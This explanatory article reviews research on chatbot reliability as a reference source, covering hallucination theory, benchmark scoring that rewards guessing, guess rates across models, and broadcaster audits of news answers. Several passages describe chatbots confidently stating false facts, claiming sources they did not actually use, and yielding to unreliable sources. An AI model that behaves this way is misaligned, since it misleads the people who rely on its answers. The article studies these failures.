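# How reliable chatbot answers are as reference sources, and what content guidelines change

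## What does it mean to use a chatbot as a reference source?

A chatbot is a program that replies in ordinary language to what people type or say. The best-known chatbots, including OpenAI's ChatGPT, Google's Gemini and Anthropic's Claude, run on large language models, which are neural networks that have learned statistical patterns from enormous amounts of text. People use a chatbot as a reference source when they ask it for a fact they would once have looked up in an encyclopedia, a newspaper or an official website, such as a drug's side effects, the year of a treaty or a passport office's opening hours. Chatbot companies write content guidelines, which are rules on what a chatbot should say, decline to say, qualify or support with a source.

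### How many people look things up this way

*Americans and AI 2026* (Gottfried, Bishop and colleagues, 2026), published in June, reports a Pew Research Center survey of 5,119 US adults conducted from February 17 to 23. In the survey, 49% of adults said they used chatbots, and 24% used them daily. The most common purpose was searching for information, which 42% of all adults did, or 86% of chatbot users. A fifth of adults asked chatbots for medical advice, and 13% got news from them.

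The figure for August 2024 was 33%, but Pew asked then whether people had ever used a chatbot, and in 2026 it asked whether they "ever use" one. If anything, fewer people should say yes to the newer question, so the growth is probably real. Many people also get machine-written answers without opening a chatbot. In the same survey, 60% said they read the AI summaries at the top of search results, and another 10% were not sure whether they did.

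News is a smaller use. *Emerging uses of AI chatbots for news* (2026), a chapter of the Digital News Report (2026) from the Reuters Institute at Oxford, puts weekly use of chatbots for news at 10%, up from 7% a year earlier. The report draws on a YouGov survey of almost 100,000 people in 48 markets. Only 1% called chatbots their main source. Weekly use is 17% in the youngest age group and 5% in the oldest. The growth came largely from parts of Asia, Africa, Latin America and Southern and Eastern Europe, while the UK and the US saw no rise, according to Press Gazette, a trade publication for journalists. A third of the people who use chatbots for news ask them how reliable a news source is, even though one would normally check a chatbot against those sources.

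### How a chatbot produces an answer

A chatbot starts as a base model, which a developer trains to continue text. The network receives a passage and predicts the next token (a word or a piece of one), and the training procedure adjusts the network's internal numbers to make the right token more likely next time. After enough repetitions, the network can assign a probability to every possible next token given the tokens before it, P(xₜ | x₁, …, xₜ₋₁). To write, the program draws a token from that distribution, appends it, and repeats. This procedure never looks anything up. If thousands of training pages give the same year for a treaty, that year gets a high probability. A base model is also poor at conversation. Given a question about a registration deadline, it may well produce three more questions, because questions often come in lists.

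The developer then tunes the base model on conversations and on human preferences. Raters compare several answers to the same prompt and choose the one they prefer, and further training makes answers of that kind more likely. This tuning turns a model that continues text into one that replies. The raters' judgment therefore shapes the model, and a rater who does not know a fact, such as a deadline, cannot mark down an answer for getting it wrong.

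In the public apps, the company next adds a system prompt, a set of standing instructions placed before every conversation. Users usually don't see it. These prompts can include facts as well as instructions on how the chatbot should behave. The software developer Willison (2026) quoted a passage from the prompt for Claude Opus 5 about an export-control episode of June 2026, which came after the end of the model's training text. The passage gives the dates, links to Anthropic's statement, and includes an instruction to check for newer information when search is available.

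Finally, some products offer retrieval. The model sends a request to a search tool, the tool adds text from web pages to the conversation, and the model writes its answer with that text as part of its input. This gives the answer a source that a reader can open. But the model still writes token by token, so a sentence may not match the page it cites.

### What a reference work has that a chatbot lacks

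A chatbot writes a new answer each time someone asks a question, whereas everyone who opens the same edition of an encyclopedia reads the same words. An encyclopedia entry also lists its sources, and a reader who spots a mistake can write to an editor, who changes the entry for everybody. Someone who points out a chatbot's mistake may get an apology and a better answer, but this corrects only that conversation, and the next person to ask may get the same mistake.

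A chatbot's repeat answers to the same question can differ more in their sources than in their advice. Pu, Chang and colleagues (2026), in *Challenges of Auditing*, put 50 patients' questions to two OpenAI models, three times each, in fresh sessions with no history. For GPT-5.4, which had web search on, they measured how much the web pages cited in repeat answers overlapped, dividing the number of shared pages by the number of distinct pages across both answers. Two answers that cite six pages each and share one have an overlap of 1/11, or 9%. The average for the same question by the same route was only 17–18%, while the diagnoses, tests and referrals that answers brought up overlapped by about 62%. So a person who asks twice will probably get broadly similar advice based on mostly different sources, which is a problem for anyone who wants to check a source that someone else saw.

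Whether an answer is right also varies from run to run, though less. Wang, Baumann and colleagues (2026), in *API Benchmark Scores Do Not Reliably Transfer to Chatbot Interfaces*, ran test questions five times each on ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini. In the public apps, two runs of the same question were both right or both wrong 94.8% of the time. This figure makes chatbots seem closer to a fixed text than they are, because many of the questions were easy for the models, and answers to easy questions rarely switch between right and wrong. If a system gets a question right with probability p, two independent runs agree with probability p² + (1 − p)², so a question it gets right nine times in ten gives 82% agreement. The measure also counts two different wrong answers as agreement. Changing the question's form adds more variation, and Wang and colleagues cite earlier work in which scores changed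 with the prompt's formatting.

The chatbot itself also changes while people are using it. OpenAI's *Model Release Notes* list the changes to ChatGPT by date. In January 2026 the company reduced the time GPT-5.2 Thinking spent on answers at two settings, because users preferred faster replies. It also accidentally reduced the time at a third setting, meant for longer thinking, and restored it on February 4. An update on March 3 reduced what OpenAI considered unnecessary caveats. When the company retired its GPT-5.1 models on March 11, conversations begun with them continued on newer models. These notes are the nearest thing ChatGPT has to an edition history, but they don't list answers that were wrong. Kirgis, Hawriluk and colleagues (2026) warn in *LLM Spirals of Delusion* that companies also make many updates without announcing them, so a model can change even when its name stays the same.

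### Where content guidelines can act

Guidelines can affect a chatbot's answers at several points. For instance, developers' instructions to human raters determine whether the raters should score "I don't know" above a plausible guess.

AI companies also write principles for use in training. OpenAI publishes its principles as the *Model Spec* (2025), and Anthropic released a new version of its equivalent, a constitution for Claude, in January 2026. Claude models use the constitution to generate training conversations and rank possible responses. Both companies acknowledge that their models don't fully follow these principles. According to *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026), OpenAI usually aims to write rules that are up to three months ahead of its models' current behavior.

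The system prompt is the third place, and the easiest to change. Outsiders can read only part of it. On its *System prompts* page, Anthropic publishes one version per current model, used in some chats with web search off. It doesn't publish the versions for chats with search on, where people are most likely to be looking something up.

Companies also build filters and redirects into the product around the model. Google switches off its AI summaries for some news queries, particularly breaking stories, and shows links to original reporting instead. CyberScoop's *AI is getting better at election facts* reports that, in February 2026, Google also replaced written summaries with links for election queries in its browser's incognito mode. These rules work regardless of what the model has learned because they prevent it from answering those queries.

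OpenAI ranks the rules and instructions its models follow, and the higher-ranked one applies when two conflict. At the top are rules that no one can override, followed by the company's system-level rules, instructions from the developer who builds on the model, instructions from the user, and soft defaults. Truthfulness is a user-level default, so a developer or user can override it with an explicit instruction. This is useful for fiction or a practice debate, but it also means that a third-party chatbot built on an OpenAI model can have weaker truthfulness rules than ChatGPT. In ChatGPT, OpenAI has committed not to compromise objectivity through its own system messages.

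### From unguided to fully guided

These layers give a rough scale, and most findings about chatbot accuracy belong somewhere on it.

| Access | What shapes the answer | Who usually meets it |
|---|---|---|
| Base model | Training text alone | Researchers |
| Tuned model through the developer interface (API) | The above, plus rater preferences, written principles and any prompt the developer adds | Software makers and many academic testers |
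| Public app | The above, plus the company's system prompt, search, memory, filters and redirects | The general public |

The API gives software makers direct access to a model, often without the app's system prompt and safeguards. A model reached this way still reflects the guidelines used in its training, though people sometimes treat it as unguided. OpenAI also reserves the right to insert system messages into API traffic, and developers may not know the messages are there. The public app can also vary from one question to the next. When Pu and colleagues tested ChatGPT Health, a mode of ChatGPT with its own health training, it activated for only 42 of their 50 questions. The other eight all concerned somebody else's health, so a person asking about a relative would have used a different product from a person asking about themselves.

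Studies are often vague about whether they tested a chatbot's app or its API. Pu and colleagues note that most evaluations of health answers use the API, and that researchers often generalize from either one as though they were the same system. But their answers can differ. With GPT-5.4, 42% of API responses contained a sentence in which the model limited its own role ("I can't" or "I cannot"), compared with about 25% in the ChatGPT app. An auditor who used only the API would have overstated how often ordinary users saw such a disclaimer. With the older GPT-5.3, these statements were rare in both.

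Accuracy also differs between the API and the public app. Wang and colleagues sent identical prompts to seven systems through both, with web search off or, for Gemini, with a request not to use it. Across nine tests of knowledge, reasoning, social bias and flattery, API scores were 3.4 percentage points higher on average. The gap varied widely, reaching 19 points for GPT-5.4 Thinking on a commonsense test, and in some cases the app did better. Rankings changed most where systems had similar scores. On the factual test where scores differed most, from about 12% to 63%, the ranking was almost the same in the app as in the API. A reader can therefore probably use an API study to learn which of two very different models knows more facts, but the exact error rates may not hold for the app.

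The evidence doesn't support attributing that gap to guidelines. When Wang and colleagues added approximate copies of the apps' system prompts to the API requests, repeat answers became nearly as inconsistent as the apps', but the average size of the accuracy gap only fell from 6.5 points to 6.4. (These figures are larger than 3.4 because they ignore whether the app or the API was more accurate and cover only five systems.) The copies may have been incomplete or out of date. The researchers also could not confirm that the app and the API ran the same model under the same name, and a cheaper variant in the app would produce a gap even without guidelines.

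### Error, hallucination, abstention and harm

Suppose voter registration in a state closes on October 5. If a resident asks a chatbot for the deadline and it answers October 19, that is an error. An error rate is the share of answers, or of single claims, that someone judged wrong. If each claim has a 2% chance of being wrong, independently of the others, an answer with ten claims has about an 18% chance (1 − 0.98¹⁰) of containing at least one mistake. The same chatbot can therefore have an error rate of 2% per claim and 18% per answer. Graders also differ on omissions. An answer that gives October 5 and leaves out an earlier deadline for postal forms contains no false statement, but a strict grader might still fail it.

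A hallucination is a fluent statement that is false or unsupported and that the chatbot presents as fact. If the correct deadline is October 5, "The deadline is October 19, under the state's election code" is a hallucination. "It may be October 19, but I'm not certain" is an error but not a hallucination, because it doesn't present the date as certain. A true statement can also be a hallucination if it is unsupported, as when a chatbot gives October 5 but cites a page with no date on it. Some writers use the term only for invented material.

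Abstention means saying "I don't know" or declining to answer. A reply that sends the resident to the state election office without giving a date is an abstention, whether it comes from the model or from a redirect built into the product.

Harm is what happens to the person after they get an answer, and it is only loosely related to whether the answer was wrong. A resident who believes the deadline is October 19 and sends the form on October 12 loses their vote, but if they check the official site first, they only spend an extra minute. A wrong date that is too early, such as September 28, usually does no harm, unless the person asks on September 30, thinks the deadline has passed and gives up. Giving no date can also cause harm, because someone who asks on the evening of October 4 and doesn't look any further will miss the deadline.

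## Why do chatbots guess, and how often do they guess wrong on factual tests?

A chatbot that lacks a fact often gives a specific wrong answer instead of saying "I don't know". *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2025) traces this to two stages of development. A base model can't learn rare facts reliably from text, so it makes mistakes even if the text contains none. Developers then tune and select models using tests that give no credit for abstaining, so a model that guesses scores better than one that doesn't. Three of the four researchers worked at OpenAI, which matters a little because they put much of the blame on the field's tests. A revised version with new experiments, *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2026), appeared in *Nature*.

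### Facts that appear only once

In May 2025 the team asked DeepSeek-V3, a Chinese model, for Adam Kalai's birthday and told it to answer only if it knew. In three attempts it answered July 3, June 15 and January 1, all of which were wrong because Kalai's birthday is in the autumn.

A model learns spelling and grammar from patterns that recur across millions of examples. Nothing about a person's name or career helps to predict their birthday, so a model can only get the date from text that states it.

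To turn this into a theorem, Kalai and colleagues compare writing with an easier task, which is judging whether a statement is valid. Imagine a pile of statements, half of them true ones from the training text and half plausible falsehoods picked at random. Any language model can sort this pile. It labels a statement valid if it gives that statement a probability above 1/|E|, where |E| is the number of possible false statements. The team proves that

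error rate of the model's own writing ≥ 2 × (share of the pile sorted wrongly) − |V|/|E| − δ

Here |V| is the number of valid statements. The ratio |V|/|E| is small when there are many more wrong answers than right ones, as with a birthday, which has 364 wrong dates for each correct one. The last term, δ, is a calibration gap, the difference between the total probability the model gives to the statements it labels valid and the probability those statements have in the training text. Training keeps δ small because a model with a large gap could improve its predictions by scaling those probabilities up or down. For birthdays that never appear in the training text, no method can sort valid statements from errors better than chance, so the share sorted wrongly is close to one half and the lower limit on the error rate is close to 100%.

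Real training text covers some birthdays many times, some once and some never. *Calibrated Language Models Must Hallucinate* (Kalai and Vempala, 2023) had already studied a simpler version of this case. If 20% of the birthday facts in the training text appear exactly once, a base model should get at least about 20% of birthdays wrong. The reasoning goes back to Alan Turing, who estimated the chance of seeing something new from the share of things seen only once. By that estimate, if the training text is a large sample, roughly 20% of the birthdays in the next batch of text will belong to people the sample didn't cover. A base model that imitates the text will supply dates for those people, and nearly all of those dates will be wrong.

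The exact bound subtracts a correction of (35 + 6 ln N)/√N, where N is the number of training examples. The correction is 12 percentage points for a million examples and half a point for a billion, so the bound is informative only for very large collections of text, like those developers use.

The theory fits the fact that models rarely get a country's capital wrong, since capitals appear repeatedly in training data. But models have been notorious for inventing academic references, even though most publications are mentioned in several places. Kalai and colleagues attribute these errors to a second cause, that a neural network is a poor substitute for a database of titles. They explain letter-counting mistakes similarly. DeepSeek-V3 answered "2" or "3" when asked how many Ds are in DEEPSEEK, because it receives the word as tokens (D, EEP, SEE, K) instead of letters. DeepSeek-R1, which writes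 out its reasoning first, spelled the word and got 1.

The theory has one explanation for errors about rare facts and another for errors about common ones, so it can account for almost any error and is hard to refute as a whole. The claim about rare facts can be tested separately, and Kalai and colleagues cite later experiments by Miao and Kearns that largely support it.

The theorem also applies only to base models. OpenAI's *Why language models hallucinate*, a summary for general readers, rejects the idea that hallucinations are inevitable, because a program with a list of stored answers and a calculator could avoid them by answering "I don't know" to everything else. The theorem therefore explains where wrong guesses come from, but not why tuning hasn't removed them.

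### Why a guess scores better than "I don't know"

Most tests give a model 1 point for a right answer and 0 for anything else. If a model's best answer has probability p of being right, guessing scores p points on average and abstaining scores 0. Even guessing someone's birthday at random, with a 1 in 365 chance of being right, scores higher on average than saying "I don't know". Kalai and colleagues checked ten prominent tests and found that nine gave essentially no credit for "I don't know". In the tenth, WildBench, the grading instructions could score an abstention lower than an answer containing made-up facts.

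A penalty for wrong answers changes this. Suppose a wrong answer costs L points. The expected score for answering is

p × 1 − (1 − p) × L

The expected score for answering is above zero, the score for abstaining, only if p > L/(1 + L). To make a model answer only when its confidence is above a threshold t, L should be t/(1 − t), since L/(1 + L) then equals t.

For a threshold of 75%, the penalty is 0.75/0.25 = 3 points. The 2025 paper mistakenly prints 2. At 80% confidence, the expected score for answering is 0.8 − 0.2 × 3 = 0.2 points, so the model should answer. At 70%, it is 0.7 − 0.3 × 3 = −0.2, so the model should abstain. At exactly 75%, answering and abstaining have the same expected score. A threshold of 50% needs a penalty of 1, and a threshold of 90% needs a penalty of 9.

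The choice of penalty can change which model looks better. Kalai and colleagues ran two OpenAI models on SimpleQA, a test of short factual questions. The last two columns of this table show the models' results with the penalties applied.

| Model | Right | Wrong | Abstained | Score with penalty 1 | Score with penalty 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5-mini | 16.0% | 20.8% | 63.2% | −4.8 | −46.4 |
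| o4-mini | 20.6% | 76.8% | 2.6% | −56.2 | −209.8 |

In the ordinary test, o4-mini was more accurate than GPT-5-mini but gave nearly four times as many wrong answers. When the researchers told both models to make their best guess, GPT-5-mini got 21.8% right and o4-mini 20.2%. GPT-5-mini's lower accuracy in the ordinary test therefore came from leaving questions unanswered rather than from having less knowledge.

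The team then tried a simple fix on four larger models. Each model answered a question twice, compared its two answers, and abstained if they disagreed. The shares of wrong answers below were calculated by subtraction from the published scores.

| Model | Right, before and after | Wrong, before and after |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 71% → 61% | 28% → 9% |
| GPT-5 | 49% → 42% | 44% → 14% |
| Grok 4 | 49% → 36% | 47% → 15% |
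| Claude Opus 4.5 | 37% → 34% | 30% → 20% |

Gemini 3 Pro gave 10 fewer right answers and 19 fewer wrong ones per hundred questions, a trade most people looking something up would accept. Yet all four models would drop on a leaderboard that counts only right answers. This is good evidence that accuracy scores discourage a useful fix. It doesn't show how much those scores have influenced any company's training, and OpenAI did release GPT-5-mini, which guessed less and scored lower.

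Better tests might not be enough, because human raters also help tune chatbots. *On the Fundamental Limits of LLMs at Scale* (2025) cites evidence that raters often prefer confident, fluent answers to hedged ones, so training on their preferences can favor a confident tone over accuracy.

At least one prominent leaderboard, the Intelligence Index, has moved toward the scoring Kalai and colleagues want. The index is an overall ranking of AI models published by the testing firm Artificial Analysis. According to Raschka's *AA Intelligence Index*, version 5.0 gives 10% of its weight to accuracy on factual questions and 5% to avoiding wrong answers.

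### Old facts, false premises and bad pages

Abstaining helps when a model's confidence is low, but models also give some wrong answers with high confidence, most simply when their knowledge is outdated. Artificial Analysis' *GPT-6 Astra* page lists that model's knowledge as ending in April 2026, and OpenAI released it in September. If a minister resigned in June, thousands of training pages would name the old minister and none would name the new one. The training data would support a confident answer, and no scoring rule would make the model abstain.

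Training text also contains falsehoods. TruthfulQA, a 2022 test, measured whether models repeated popular misconceptions. It is mostly of historical interest now, and Kalai and colleagues note that tuning has reduced such errors.

Other errors start with a false premise in the question. Someone might ask why Denmark left the European Union, which it hasn't done. In ordinary text, reasons usually follow a "why" question, so a model that continues text tends to supply some. It should correct the premise instead, but a test in which every question has one short right answer doesn't measure whether it does.

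Searching the web can fix outdated knowledge, and several studies have found that it reduces hallucination, but it can also bring in an inaccurate page. In *Information Discernment in Large Language Models*, Ashkinaze, Kurek and colleagues (2026) examined what happens when a source contradicts a model. They asked 13 models questions with numerical answers, such as the teacher-to-pupil ratio in Angola in 1984. Then they told the model that a named news site gave a figure, and asked again. The figure was the true answer multiplied by 1/3, 1/2, 1, 2 or 3. They used 132 news sites, ranging from reliable to unreliable and from popular to obscure, across nearly 670,000 trials.

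When a model's first answer was right and it then saw a single wrong figure attributed to a source, GPT-5 kept its answer 92% of the time, GPT-4o 87%, and Claude 3.5 Sonnet only 53%. Across all models, a wrong answer got worse in 22.1% of all trials and better in 21.3%. Most of the claims in the experiment were false by design, and real search results are probably right much more often, so these last two figures probably understate how much search helps.

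More worryingly, a source's reliability had little to do with how much the models changed their answers (a correlation of 0.03), and nor did its popularity (0.07). A sensible reader would change their mind more for a reliable newspaper than for a fringe site. Newer and larger models were better at keeping correct answers and at accepting figures that moved them closer to the truth, but no better at telling good sources from bad. When Ashkinaze and colleagues asked the models to rate each site's reliability, the ratings had a correlation of 0.41 with established ones, so the models had some information about reliability but made little use of it without being asked.

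Outside information also helped most on the question sets where models were already accurate, which suggests that search may not fill the gaps in a model's knowledge.

The newest model in the experiment, GPT-5, dates from August 2025, so current models may well resist false figures better. The researchers also quoted the sources to the models instead of letting them search. When they told two models that a web search had confirmed what the site said, those models were just as insensitive to reliability.

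### How the factual tests work

SimpleQA, which OpenAI released in 2024, has 4,326 questions, each with a single short answer, such as the years in which Antonio López de Santa Anna was vice president. Its makers mostly kept questions that earlier OpenAI models had got wrong. A language model grades each reply as correct, incorrect or not attempted. According to Kalai and colleagues, companies often quote accuracy alone as the headline result, which isn't what the test's makers intended. Google researchers later removed duplicates, fixed unreliable reference answers and released 1,000 of the questions as SimpleQA Verified.

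AA-Omniscience, which Artificial Analysis launched in November 2025, covers more specialized knowledge in six domains: business; health; law; software engineering; the humanities and social sciences; and science, engineering and mathematics. Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience* page describes an original set of 6,000 questions, which an AI agent wrote from academic and industry sources. The main score is the percentage of right answers minus the percentage of wrong ones, and abstaining neither adds nor subtracts points. This corresponds to a penalty of 1 and a threshold of 50% in the scoring rule. Artificial Analysis (2025) justified this scoring by arguing that a model should never make up facts, whereas an attempt that might fail can still be useful in a task like coding.

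Since August 2026, the grader has been GPT-5.6 Luna, an OpenAI model chosen because it agreed well with human judgment (Artificial Analysis, 2026). It can make mistakes, though short answers leave less room for them than long ones. A more serious concern is that models might have seen the published questions in training. Artificial Analysis' page on the current version, *AA-Omniscience v1.1*, compares 86 models' scores on public and private questions. The average difference was only 0.2 points, so memorized questions probably aren't inflating the results much.

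### What a guess rate measures

Artificial Analysis also publishes a "hallucination rate", which is the number of wrong answers divided by the number of questions the model didn't get right, including partly right answers and abstentions. "Guess rate" is a clearer name, because the figure leaves out the questions the model answered correctly.

This number is easy to misread. Gemini 3 Pro's rate of 88% means that it gave wrong answers to 88% of the 46% of questions it didn't get right, or about 40% of the whole test. A DeepLearning.AI article, *Independent AI testing authority turns from saturated knowledge benchmarks*, reports that rate alongside 54% accuracy but defines it as wrong answers divided by total answers. Under that definition, the model's right and wrong answers would add up to 142% of the total.

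The general formula is

share of wrong answers = (1 − share of right answers) × guess rate

So a model with a lower guess rate can give more wrong answers. Here are two invented models:

| | Right | Guess rate | Wrong | No answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model A | 80% | 50% | 10% | 10% |
| Model B | 20% | 20% | 16% | 64% |

Model B is far more likely than Model A to abstain when it lacks an answer, but it lacks answers to so many questions that it still makes more mistakes.

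A guess rate can also rise without any extra errors. Suppose a model gets 50 questions right, gets 20 wrong and abstains on 30. Its guess rate is 20 out of 50, or 40%. If the next version correctly answers 20 of the skipped questions and nothing else changes, the guess rate rises to 20 out of 30, or 67%, although the model is more useful and no less accurate on any question.

### Guess rates in autumn 2026

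In October and November 2026, Artificial Analysis reported a guess rate of 59% for OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra and 50% for Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5, both at maximum effort. The effort setting controls how much a model reasons before it answers. Google's models had much lower rates, at 11% for Gemini 4 Carbon on high effort and 4% for Gemini 4 Argon.

By December the top model on the test was Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2, according to Artificial Analysis. At maximum effort it got 79% of questions right and had a net score of 67, so it answered about 12% of questions wrong. That is roughly 57% of the questions it didn't get right. Fable 5.2 guesses about as readily as GPT-6.2 Astra, and it leads because it misses so few questions.

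The December rankings also limit how accurate the other models could be. Fable 5.2 took the top three places at different effort settings, and its third-place net score was 64, so every other model scored 64 or less. Any other model with guess rate g therefore answered at most (0.64 + g)/(1 + g) of the questions correctly. The limits in this table are approximate because the guess rates and the rankings come from slightly different dates.

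| Model | Guess rate | Right | Wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5.2 (maximum effort) | about 57% | 79% | about 12% |
| GPT-6.2 Astra (maximum effort) | 59% | at most 77% | at least 13% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 (maximum effort) | 50% | at most 76% | at least 12% |
| Gemini 4 Carbon (high effort) | 11% | at most 68% | 4–11% |
| Gemini 4 Argon | 4% | at most 65% | 1–4% |

Argon makes very few mistakes, but it leaves at least a third of the questions without a full answer, compared with about 9% for Fable 5.2. Which is better depends on how serious a mistake is. Fable 5.2 scores higher with a penalty of 1 for each mistake. With a penalty of 3, its score falls to about 43, and Argon would beat it by getting half the questions right. A model like Argon is probably better for checking a drug dose, but might not be for settling a bet.

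A model doesn't need much knowledge to have a very low guess rate. The lowest rate on the test in September was 1%, which Artificial Analysis recorded for MiniCPM5-1B, a tiny model. Effort also affects the rate, which for Gemini 4 Carbon was 4% at medium effort and 11% at high.

All these results are far better than those of a year earlier. When the test was new, only four of 40 models gave more right answers than wrong ones, and the best net score was 13, according to The Decoder's *Gemini 3 Pro tops new AI reliability benchmark*. The best accuracy rose from 57% in April 2026 to 67% in September and 79% in December, even though Artificial Analysis had removed the easiest questions in October. Guessing has also become less common in some model families. Artificial Analysis (2026) found that the guess rate fell from 92% for GPT-5.6 Sol to 51% for its successor, GPT-6 Astra, while accuracy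 rose by 4 points. The rate for GPT-6.2 Astra is higher, at 59%, but without its exact accuracy we can't tell whether it gives more wrong answers than GPT-6 Astra.

### Why hard tests don't give everyday error rates

A test that every model passes can't rank models, so test makers look for questions that models get wrong. SimpleQA used such questions from the start. In October 2026, Artificial Analysis dropped the questions that had become too easy from its AA-Omniscience test, and most models' scores fell immediately, although the models hadn't changed. A 12% error rate on AA-Omniscience therefore depends on which questions the firm kept.

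Most of what people ask chatbots is easier than the questions on these tests. If 95 of every 100 questions were about well-known facts, with an error rate of 1%, and the other five were obscure, with an error rate of 40%, the overall error rate would be about 3%. A test of only the obscure questions would show 40%. Public apps can also search the web, while these tests mainly measure what a model can recall.

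Company figures can differ from outside ones by even more. Fortune's *OpenAI quietly boosts some of Astra's evaluation metrics amid rare delay* (2026) reports that OpenAI first gave GPT-6 Astra a hallucination rate of 4.2% in its launch post, then changed it to 2% within hours. In the same month, Artificial Analysis put the model's rate at 51%. The gap is too large to come from rounding or chance, so the two companies must have been using "hallucination rate" to mean different things.

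Chatbots may still do worse on everyday questions than on hard tests, because everyday questions can contain false premises or concern last week's news. Chatbots also often answer them in several paragraphs, and each claim could be wrong. Audits that put ordinary questions to the public apps measure these errors more directly.

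## How often do chatbots get the news wrong or repeat false claims?

Audits of chatbots' news answers report very different failure rates, partly because they count different things as failures. In one large study, journalists found significant issues in 45% of answers to ordinary news questions, but they counted missing sources and context as well as false statements. In a test on foreign propaganda, 7% of answers failed, counting only those that left a false story unchallenged.

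### What 22 broadcasters found

*News Integrity in AI Assistants* (2025) is a BBC-led study from the European Broadcasting Union (EBU), an alliance of public broadcasters. Twenty-two broadcasters in 18 countries tested the free versions of ChatGPT, Gemini, Microsoft's Copilot and Perplexity, a chatbot built around web search. They asked 30 core questions in 14 languages between May 24 and June 10, 2025. The questions came from real audience searches, such as "Who is the Pope?" and "How did Trump calculate the tariffs?" In all, 271 journalists graded 2,709 answers to these questions and 353 answers to extra local ones, without knowing which chatbot had written each answer.

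Of the answers to core questions, 45% had at least one significant issue, and 81% had some issue. Sourcing was the most common significant problem, affecting 31% of answers, followed by accuracy at 20% and missing context at 14%. In 6% of answers, the chatbot seriously confused opinion with fact.

A "significant issue" is a much broader category than a false statement. The journalists graded each answer on several criteria, and a bad grade on any one of them put the answer in the 45%. An answer that correctly said how many countries would host the 2026 World Cup but linked to no source would count.

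The published counts also show how the journalists rated factual accuracy alone. The journalists rated 50% of answers as completely accurate, 31% as having minor inaccuracies, and 17% as having inaccuracies that could materially mislead a reader. (The 20% above is higher because it includes misquotations.) The 17% is the study's closest figure to an ordinary error rate, and ranking the chatbots by it gives a different order.

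| Chatbot | Any significant issue | Significant sourcing issue | Significant factual inaccuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini | 76% | 72% | 14% |
| Copilot | 37% | 15% | 18% |
| ChatGPT | 36% | 24% | 20% |
| Perplexity | 30% | 15% | 16% |

Gemini had by far the worst overall result but the fewest serious factual inaccuracies. However, a fifth of its answers that quoted someone had a significant problem with the quotation. With quotations included, all four chatbots had similar rates of serious inaccuracy, between 18% and 22% of answers.

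Gemini did badly because of its sourcing. In 42% of its answers it gave no link to a specific page, and in 54% it made claims about sources that were wrong or impossible to check, such as "according to Radio France" next to a link to a different outlet. No other chatbot did this in more than 4% of answers. The broadcasters may have caused some of these problems by beginning each question with an instruction like "Use NPR sources where possible". The EBU suggests that Gemini responded by naming the broadcaster as its source without finding the pages. Few ordinary users type such instructions, so Gemini's 76% probably overstates the problems they would have seen.

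Columbia University's Tow Center for Digital Journalism gave eight AI search tools excerpts from articles and asked where each excerpt came from. The tools failed 60% of the time, according to the German broadcaster DW, and the best of them, Perplexity, failed 37% of the time.

### Old news and moving stories

Many of the factual errors were outdated information. In late May 2025, ChatGPT, Copilot and Gemini each told a broadcaster that Francis was still pope, though he had died in April. Copilot gave the date of his death in the same answer. Asked about bird flu, Copilot also said that a vaccine trial was under way in Oxford. It based this on a 2006 BBC article found through web search, which is meant to correct outdated knowledge.

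Gemini rejected a true premise when asked why NASA astronauts had been stuck in space. It denied that they had been stuck and suggested the user might be thinking of a science fiction film. Two astronauts had spent nine months on the International Space Station instead of the planned eight days.

The rate of significant issues varied widely by question. Excluding sourcing problems, 47% of answers about the death toll in the Myanmar earthquake had a significant issue, compared with 9% of answers about the number of World Cup host countries. A death toll changes for weeks, and a chatbot that combines articles from different days can easily produce a number that was never right. "Is Türkiye in the EU?" needs only a one-word answer, but 18% of responses had a significant issue, so many of those problems must have been in the accompanying explanation. In one case, Perplexity changed the wording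 of a European Parliament statement but kept it in quotation marks.

### How far to trust the 45%

The graders work for organizations that compete with chatbots for readers, and the EBU used the study to call for regulation and more control over how AI companies use news. Hiding the chatbots' names kept the journalists from favoring one company, but it couldn't stop them from being strict with all four. However, the broadcasters checked that every significant issue was supported by clear evidence.

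Graders seem to have differed in strictness. DW's *News Integrity in AI Assistants* reports notable flaws in 53% of the answers its own journalists graded, while the BBC found significant issues in 37%. Both broadcasters asked their questions in English, so the gap is probably due partly to the graders and partly to the different sources each broadcaster told the chatbots to use.

A larger gap in the evidence is that nobody graded the broadcasters' own articles on the same scale. Some news stories would also fail a test of context or of separating opinion from fact. Without that comparison, we can't use the 45% to work out how much worse off a person is for asking a chatbot instead of reading the news. The EBU accepts that news organizations make such errors too, but argues that they at least have ways of correcting them.

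Many broadcasters normally block chatbots from reading their sites, but they lifted the blocks while collecting answers for the test. This made the chatbots look better than they would in ordinary use, when they have fewer good sources to draw on.

### Did the answers improve?

In December 2024, the BBC ran a smaller test on the same four chatbots and found significant issues in 51% of 362 answers. Gemini's rate was above 60%, according to The Decoder. In the 2025 round, the BBC's figure fell to 37% of 237 answers. Failures to separate opinion from fact fell from 12% to 3%, and significant accuracy problems fell from 31% to 25%.

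With samples of this size, the 14-point fall is too large to be chance, but the 6-point fall in accuracy problems could be. The first round used paid versions of ChatGPT, Copilot and Perplexity, and the second used free ones, which should have made the later results look worse. But the broadcasters also had to choose their questions further in advance in 2025, which should have made the later results look better, because fewer questions concerned developing stories, the kind chatbots handle worst. The answers probably did improve, mostly in how they presented information, but it is less clear that they became more accurate.

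These results are old because ChatGPT was running GPT-4o and Gemini was running 2.5 Flash, and both companies have since replaced those models several times. According to DW's summary, the EBU and its members wanted to continue the research on a rolling basis. Until there are new figures, the study is better evidence of the kinds of mistakes chatbots make with news than of how often the chatbots of late 2026 make them.

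### The same questions every day for ten weeks

More recent evidence comes from a benchmark that Full Fact, a British fact-checking charity, launched in 2026. For its first report, *Wrong on Sunday, right on Monday*, staff put the same questions to leading chatbots every day for ten weeks and graded the answers to 22 of the questions by hand. They checked whether the answers were accurate, current, open about sources and uncertainty, and consistent from day to day. The fifth criterion, civic responsibility, covered balance and avoiding misinformation on democratic questions.

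The results were better than the EBU's headline suggests. The chatbots were reliably accurate on many of the questions, and none repeated the central falsehood behind the more sensitive topics, such as voter ID and asylum support. Most problems involved details that change over time or vary by place.

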